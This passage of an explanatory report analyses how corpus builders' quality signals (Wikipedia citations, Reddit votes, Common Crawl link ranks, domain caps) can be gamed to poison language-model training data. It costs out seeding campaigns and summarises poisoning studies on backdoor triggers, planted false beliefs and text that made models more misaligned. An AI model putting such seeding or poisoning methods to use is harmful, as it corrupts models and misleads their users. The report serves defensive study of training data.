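| Sites that the links lead to | Planted links on the snapshot date | Planted links at least 180 days old |
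|---|---|---|
| Not yet rated (median life of 146 days) | 211 | 90 |
| Deprecated or blacklisted (median life of 45 days) | 65 | 4 |

The rule removes 94% of the planted links to rated sites but only 57% of those to unrated sites. It also excludes legitimate citations about recent events until they are old enough.

A patient seeder would put links in articles that few people read. In the English study, heavily viewed articles had lower shares of risky references than random ones. A link can last five years in a rarely read article without anyone checking it, so a corpus builder could require a minimum number of later edits by other people instead of a minimum age.

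Neither rule helps when a cited domain lapses and somebody else buys it, because a citation that has survived for ten years looks better than almost any link a seeder could plant. A builder can avoid collecting the new owner's text by using an archived copy from around the date of the citation, where one exists. That copy is also closer to what the editor read.

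## Reader votes as a filter

Voting for a link takes a single click, while citing it on Wikipedia requires an edit that others can undo. The votes that have most influenced language models come from Reddit, where users post links and text to themed forums called subreddits. Other users vote each post up or down, and the post's score, also called karma, is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

### WebText and its copies

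OpenAI wanted a large and varied corpus for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but found that many Common Crawl pages were unintelligible, and checking them by hand would have cost too much. It instead collected every page linked from a Reddit post with a score of at least 3 (Radford, Wu et al., 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). It treated the score as a rough sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or just funny.

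The rule produced 45 million links, all posted before 2018. Removing duplicates and Wikipedia pages and doing some other cleaning left just over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, which the researchers called WebText. GPT-2, which was trained on WebText, set records on seven of eight language-modelling tests without training on those tests. But the researchers didn't train the same model on pages chosen without votes, so the result doesn't show how much the rule helped.

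OpenAI never released WebText. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen followed the same rule to build an open copy, OpenWebText, with 8.01 million documents, according to *WebText Background* by the research group EleutherAI. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive output from language models, found an overlap of only about 29% between the two. EleutherAI then made OpenWebText2, which covers links posted up to April 2020 and has 17.1 million documents, or 66 GB. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) notes that the original archive of Reddit posts is no longer public, since Reddit changed its terms. OpenWebText2 would therefore be difficult to extend now.

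Many of the sites in OpenWebText are news sites, and some are unreliable. *RealToxicityPrompts* identified 2.3 million documents that were in both WebText and OpenWebText. At least 272,000 of them, or 12%, came from news sites with low or mixed reliability ratings. GPT-2's training data also included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a subreddit that Reddit had quarantined (restricted access to). Votes evidently didn't keep out unreliable sources, though a page shared on r/The_Donald isn't necessarily false and may have been popular elsewhere too.

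### Classifiers trained on voted text

For GPT-3, OpenAI used WebText to choose pages from the much larger Common Crawl archive. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains, it trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages. It kept a page with score *s* if a random number was greater than 1 − *s*. The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution, which made the chance of keeping a page

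(2 − *s*)^−9.

None of these pages needed a reader vote to be included. OpenAI kept every page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and about one in 500 at 0, because OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few unusual ones.

The classifier that Li and colleagues built for DataComp-LM also learned partly from votes, since about half of its 200,000 examples of good text came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Each of these examples combined a question with its highest-scoring answer. The answer needed a score of at least 5, and the question needed a score of at least 0 and at least three comments. The other half were instructions with answers, mostly machine-written, that had not been voted on by Reddit users.

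Recent open pipelines still use these examples. *Gaperon* (2025) notes that the classifier filtered OLMo 2's training data. *Olmo 3* kept the forum answers in the training data for its own classifier. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes the original classifier as a strong method for filtering web-scale data.

The votes mainly give these pipelines a preference for a certain style. When Shum and colleagues examined the classifier from Li and colleagues, the words and symbols that raised a page's score most included "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "Edit:" and "ELI5", the abbreviation of the forum's name. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples. That classifier gave some nonsensical pages a 100% probability of being high quality, and some clear,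 informative ones 0%. The researchers were looking at outliers, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

*Gaperon* raises another concern, that a classifier's training examples can make it favour text resembling benchmark questions. A model trained on such text might get better test scores without being more capable in general. To check for this, Li and colleagues searched the training pages for questions and answers from two benchmarks and removed those they found. The model's scores on both benchmarks rose slightly, so copied questions probably don't explain its good results on them.

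### What a score of 3 proves

A new Reddit post starts with a score of 1, because Reddit counts the submitter's own vote. If the rye-bread blogger posts a link to the recipe and two friends upvote it, the page meets WebText's threshold of 3.

OpenWebText2 can require even less. EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication* explains that the pipeline adds up the scores of all posts that link to a page. The blogger could post the recipe to three subreddits and reach a total of 3 without anyone else voting. A negative score on one post would lower the total, but readers probably ignore most bad links rather than downvote them.

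A low score may mean only that a page had a dull title or was posted at the wrong time of day. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites a finding that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. In another study it covers, posts with good titles scored three times as high as posts with bad ones.

A vote filter also favours pages that interest the small and unusual group of people who vote. *RealToxicityPrompts* points out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Many of them rarely vote. *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit* (2017) started with 309 volunteers but used data from only 186, because many of the others visited often without opening or voting on many posts.

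### Experiments with false votes

Early votes influence later ones. Muchnik et al. tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) by randomly changing the ratings of comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A false upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Users tended to correct false downvotes.

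In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Their program gave each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote, chosen at random, and recorded the scores four days later. They subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups.

| False vote | Effect on a post's final score | Effect on a comment's final score |
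|---|---|---|
| One upvote | +11% | No significant change |
| One downvote | −5% | −37% |

Posts with a false upvote were also 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Glenski and Weninger think the vote worked mainly by making posts more visible. Reddit's ranking formula, as given in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), uses the logarithm of a post's score, so going from 1 to 10 helps a post as much as going from 10 to 100.

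The results for comments matter for classifiers like the one from Li and colleagues, which learn from the highest-scoring answer to each question. Someone who wants a planted answer chosen might do better to downvote competing answers than to upvote the planted one.

The Reddit experiment also shows that false votes can go unnoticed. The program cast about 129,000 votes on posts and comments in 2013 and 2014, and the researchers' regular checks found no sign that Reddit was blocking or ignoring them. But a seeder's accounts would be much easier to spot because they would keep voting for the same few websites, whereas the program spread its votes randomly across the site.

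### What Reddit removes

Reddit revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to a June 2026 post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, which PPC Land reported. The company also removes about 100,000 accounts a day. It uses language models to look for suspicious behaviour from the moment someone creates an account, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. It also requires some accounts that look automated to prove that a human is using them.

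These figures show that many people try to manipulate votes, but not how often they succeed. Two million could be nearly all the false votes or a small part of them. PPC Land also reports that moderators had seen bot farms using a privacy setting to hide their accounts' posting histories.

Reddit's vote removals help a corpus builder only if they happen before someone records the scores. A dataset that stores a post's score on its first day may include votes that Reddit removes the next day. The builder also can't check the votes independently, because Reddit shows a post's score but not who voted for it.

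### Thresholds of 3, 30 and 300

A higher threshold takes more false votes to reach, but it also excludes more honest pages. At least half of the posts in the Reddit experiment ended with a score of 2 or less. *The Pile* (2021) reports that 17.1 million of OpenWebText2's 69.5 million documents remained after EleutherAI applied the threshold of 3 and removed near-duplicates. The threshold alone therefore excluded at most 75% of the documents.

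For a rough comparison of higher thresholds, suppose Reddit users have linked to one million honest pages. Half of these pages reach a score of 3, a fifth of those reach 30, and a fifth of those reach 300. The last two fractions are invented. A seeder posts 1,000 pages that get no honest votes, and each false account can vote once on every post.

| | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 30 | Threshold of 300 |
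|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts needed | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Honest pages lost | 500,000 | 900,000 | 980,000 |
| Votes needed to admit all 1,000 seeded pages | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Seeded share if the seeder casts them all | 0.20% | 0.99% | 4.76% |
| Seeded share if the seeder can cast only 3,000 votes | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The same three accounts can vote for all 1,000 pages, so adding pages doesn't require more accounts. With a threshold of 3, the seeder's main obstacle is therefore the risk that Reddit notices the accounts voting together. Raising the threshold to 300 means the seeder has to keep 300 accounts from being noticed.

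If the seeder can cast at most 3,000 votes, raising the threshold from 3 to 300 cuts the seeded share of the corpus to a quarter of its previous value, but it also discards 96% of the honest pages that the lower threshold admitted. A seeder with enough accounts to get the same 1,000 pages past the higher threshold would benefit from the change, because those pages would then make up nearly 5% of a much smaller corpus.

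Honest readers would probably supply some of the votes. A seeder with an interesting article might need only a few false votes to get it noticed, so the table may overstate the cost of reaching 30 or 300 votes. At a threshold of 3, the seeder can supply all the votes.

### False votes in a classifier's examples

When a corpus builder applies a vote threshold directly, every page that gets enough false votes enters the corpus. A classifier trained on voted pages is less vulnerable because each page with false votes is only one training example among many. If a seeder got 100 planted answers into the 200,000 examples of good text that Li and colleagues used, those answers would make up 0.05% of the examples and would hardly change the weights of common words.

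A rare word could be an exception. If the seeder put the same invented word in all 100 answers and it appeared nowhere else, the classifier might learn to treat it as a sign of quality. The seeder could then add that word to other pages to raise their scores. Nobody seems to have tested this on a classifier trained on votes. It would work only if the seeder planted the answers before the builder collected the examples, because new votes can't change an existing classifier.

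As with the classifier trained on Wikipedia's references, a seeder can more easily copy the style of the examples. A page that opens with a question starting with "Why", followed by "Answer:", has two of the features that the classifier from Li and colleagues scores highest.

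## What changes when seeders know the signals

A seeder can check link scores almost as easily as a published classifier's scores, because Common Crawl releases new link scores every month. After buying a link, the seeder can see in the next release or two whether it raised their site's score.

### Public ranks

Common Crawl has published advice for marketers on using the scores on its own blog. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026) suggested comparing a site's scores with its competitors' and choosing link sources by their position in the graph. He wrote that one link from a site deep in the web's core could raise harmonic centrality more than dozens from isolated sites, and the formula supports this claim.

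Free tools make link-graph signals easy to check. CC rank checker's *Domain rankings by harmonic centrality and PageRank* covers 25.1 million domains across 16 releases. *The Hidden Authority Signal*, by the tool's developer (Yesilyurt, 2026), describes scanning expired domains, finding a few with decent ranks and saving them for experiments. *Built two free SEO tools on CC Web Graph data* (Aussie Picker “As I See It” No BS, 2026) announces a rank checker for 120 million domains and a second tool that lists up to 100,000 of the domains linking to a site, with a score for each.

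In October 2026, CC rank checker listed two sites that had risen by more than 80,000 places in a month. One of them, helpscout.com, went from 88,190th to 2,239th. These jumps may be measurement noise, since the set of crawled pages changes with every release and the checker also listed ten sites that fell by more than 90,000 places. Eight of those ten had ranked between 1,661st and 1,889th the month before, and six of the ten biggest risers landed between 1,297th and 1,596th. Such tight clusters suggest a shared cause, perhaps a page on a hub that the crawler fetched for one release and missed for another, in which case a place in the top 2,000 can depend on a single page.

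### Does a higher rank lead to more mentions?

According to Burns, the reasoning behind the marketing advice is that a higher score leads to more crawling, which puts more of the site in the archive and so increases its share of training text. Marketers hope that models will then mention the site more often.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A hub's link raises the score | Follows from the formula |
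| A higher score brings more crawling | Common Crawl's stated policy, but no measurement of what raising one site's score does |
| More crawling brings more training text | Measured in a few cases, with mixed results |
| More training text changes a model's answers | Measured in controlled training, but not for link-building campaigns |

The second step probably matters little to small sites, since the crawler already fetches nearly every known URL on most hosts. The closest example to a before-and-after comparison is the English site of the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 of its pages in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had started giving the domain a higher score. But the site was also growing fast and gave crawlers a full directory of its pages, so a higher score can't explain the whole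 increase.

The third step depends on how a builder cleans the archive. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page captured in several months could appear several times. A builder who removes duplicates across all crawls keeps at most one copy, and other filters can remove the page altogether. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for the output of tools that feed nonsense or false text to AI crawlers. In the crawls of January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three sites using such tools and none from five others. In FineWeb they found one page, captured in early 2025. The two counts cover different periods, so they can't be compared to work out how many such pages survive cleaning.

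DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening of an article and letting it continue. The model completed, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any text from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Word-for-word recall is a strict test, though, because a model can pick up a claim without memorizing the article it came from.

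For the last step, Burns cites an analysis in which the top page in a Google search had a 46–48% chance of being cited by an AI system, compared with 19–20% for the tenth. This is stronger evidence about search than about training, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just looked up. Yesilyurt lists it as unknown whether Common Crawl's ranks independently predict AI visibility, although the same post ends with a note describing them as one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations.

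### The Pravda network

Estimates of the network's size vary. *Link by link* (2025), by the disinformation research group ISD, reports 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Many of the sites are subdomains of a central domain, which may explain part of the difference.

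ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to the Pravda network between July 2024 and July 2025. It examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages treated the Pravda article as credible. The pages included articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. NewsGuard linked to the network to expose it, but that link counts the same as any other in a link graph. ISD thinks writers came across the articles while searching for sources, because the network publishes so much on Russia and Ukraine. If that is right, the network got links from major news outlets without buying them.

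The network would do much worse on popularity. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that one of the network's main sites gets about 955 visitors a month. A corpus builder who also required substantial traffic might have excluded that site, at least until its owners faked visits.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this, criticizing NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, choosing obscure ones and counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. The paper's researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each in two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in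 answer to very specific questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered.

The researchers conclude that the effect comes mostly from scarce coverage rather than deliberate seeding. Their numbers are a good reason to doubt that chatbots repeat the network's claims a third of the time in ordinary use. Their argument about causes is weaker, because a seeder's pages also have the least competition on topics with little honest coverage. Neither audit separates what a chatbot learned in training from what it found by searching. DFRLab couldn't settle that question with Llama either, since most Pravda articles are newer than the model's training data.

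### State media in open corpora

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for state-made text directly. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature, they compared the Chinese part of the open corpus CulturaX with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

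Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. A builder who gave those domains a weight of zero would still keep the other 88%, where people had copied or quoted the text on other sites. Comparing documents with known state articles would catch many of those copies, but the builder would need a collection of such articles.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched FineWeb and its multilingual version against a list of state media sites. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing copies that appeared in different crawls. State media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied only 0.2–0.6% of English pages. Within that group, the share from outlets under state control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply the outlets' 2025 labels to every year; with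 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The latest jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. A corpus builder can't correct this by weighting those outlets more heavily, because their newer articles are mostly missing from the crawl.

In languages with little web text, state media can supply a large share of the pages, as with Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one response, a multilingual model whose builders filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They knew of no earlier model built with such filtering.

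### How much planted text it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that 250 documents could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each planted document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but 100 weren't enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

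This is a narrow result. An unusual trigger phrase rarely appears in honest text, whereas thousands of accurate articles may contradict a false claim about a war. The researchers also didn't test whether the behaviour survives post-training, the stage that turns a model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Experiments on beliefs and preferences suggest that those usually take more text.

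| What researchers tried to plant | Amount of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Worked at every model size |
| A false fact, in an 8-billion-parameter model | 1, 100 or 500 documents | Belief rate of 0.08, 0.28 or 0.32 |
| A false fact, in another study | 2,000–10,000 documents | Belief typically emerged |
| A kinder view of China's government | 6,400 documents | More favourable than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons |
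| A preference for one company over a rival | 0.001% of training tokens | Preference rose from 52.5% to 63.7% |

The second row comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) and the third from *Believe It or Not* (2025). Both trained existing models on the planted documents, which is easier than getting the same documents to affect a model when they are mixed with trillions of other tokens. The fourth row comes from Waight and colleagues, who also started from an already trained model, one that had seen little Chinese text.

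*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last row, mixed the planted text into pretraining itself. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, when the preference was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. In a run of 14 trillion tokens, the same share would be 140 million tokens. For beliefs and preferences, it is not yet known whether a seeder would need that much or only the same 10,000 comments.

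Some seeders want to change how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects without removing them. The researchers could repeat the documents as often as they liked. An outsider can't, but a source weight above 1 would provide some of that repetition if the seeder's text was on a favoured site.

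### Weights and caps

*TARE* (2026), a paper on defences against hidden behaviours, calls data filtering a constant-factor tax. A filter that removes a fraction *p* of planted documents multiplies the number a seeder has to publish by 1/(1 − *p*). A seeder who would need 250 documents without a filter needs 2,500 if the filter removes 90% of them, and 25,000 if it removes 99%.

Suppose a source weight keeps one seeded page in twenty. The seeder then has to publish 5,000 pages to expect 250 to survive. Text costs $10 per million tokens, each page has 1,000 tokens, and a domain costs $10 a year.

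| Rule | Pages published | Domains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight or cap | 250 | 1 | $12.50 |
| Keep one page in 20 | 5,000 | 1 | $60 |
| Keep one in 20, then admit at most ten per domain | 10,000 | 25 | $350 |
| Take at most ten per domain, then keep one in 20 | 5,000 | 500 | $5,050 |

The weight alone adds less than $50 to the seeder's costs, because all the extra pages can go on the same site. A cap per registered domain makes the seeder buy more domains, and it works much better if the builder applies it before the weight. If the builder applies it afterward, the seeder can put 400 pages on each domain and be almost sure that ten get through the random draw. A cap per host would add no cost, since hosts are free.

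Caps are most useful against campaigns that rely on volume. Keeping one page in twenty would still admit 180,000 of the articles that the Pravda network published in 2024. If its 150 sites were all separate domains, the last rule in the table, which also caps pages per domain, would admit about 75. *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* (Apostol, 2025) describes another Russian network that spread across more sites. Its 300 new sites could supply 3,000 pages under the cap, and the rule would admit about 150 of them. Such a network could reach 250 by adding 200 more domains for $2,000.

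The cap would also exclude a great many legitimate pages. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl has 33.1 million registered domains, so a cap of ten pages per domain would leave at most 331 million pages, or 15% of the crawl. Encyclopedias and newspapers would lose nearly everything. A cap of 1,000 would exclude fewer pages, but the seeder would need only five domains. A builder could exempt sites that people have checked and apply the strict cap to the rest, which would protect the large sites but still exclude many good pages on unchecked ones.

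Caps also don't limit text that a seeder spreads across other people's sites. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In a simulation, 72% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for Olmo 3's web data. They estimate that a seeder would have to try 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 into a corpus. That range includes pages without comments, so a seeder who skipped those would need far fewer attempts. But the simulation left out moderators, who would delete some of the comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

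### Current or delayed scores

A builder can score pages with an older link graph instead of the newest one. The older graph omits recently bought links, so a seeder has to start buying links earlier and pay for them longer. If a builder had scored the Pravda network's November 2025 pages with the graph from a year earlier, the links the network gained during that year would not have counted.

The delay also penalizes honest newcomers, and it helps anyone who buys an expired domain, because the domain's best scores may be several years old. Using a domain's worst rank across several releases avoids rewarding those buyers if one of the releases is recent. It also prevents a one-month rise from increasing a site's weight. However, helpscout.com, which belongs to an established software company, would have to hold its new rank for months before it counted.

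### Combining signals

Whether a second signal makes seeding much harder depends on whether the method that gets pages past the first also gets them past the second. If two filters each keep one seeded page in twenty, and their decisions are independent, one page in 400 survives both. To get 250 pages into the corpus, the seeder then needs 100,000 pages instead of 5,000. If both filters keep the same pages, the second doesn't make seeding any harder.

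A seeder who can buy a passing score on each signal pays only the sum of the prices to pass them all. Le Pochat and colleagues spent $500 on links for Majestic, and forged lookups for Umbrella cost a few dollars, so passing a rule that requires both would have cost little more than the links alone. A rule that accepts either signal would be worse than using links alone, because the seeder would forge the lookups. Averaging the signals has a similar weakness if a very high score on the cheap one can make up for a low score on the other.

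A seeder can also satisfy several signals at once by buying an old news domain, which may come with links, a long history, Wikipedia citations and a place on an allowlist. The expired domains that Infoblox traced cost about $2,700 each on average, and requiring all four signals wouldn't raise the price of a domain that already has them. A successful article can satisfy more than one signal without any purchase, because a writer who finds it may link to it and a Wikipedia editor may cite it.

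A builder should therefore look for a second signal that the buyer of a domain doesn't acquire along with the first. Resetting the credit from old links when a domain changes hands removes much of what the buyer paid for, if the builder can detect the sale. Checking the new pages against the old ones means the buyer also has to imitate the previous owner. A second link score would help much less, because the same old links usually raise both scores.
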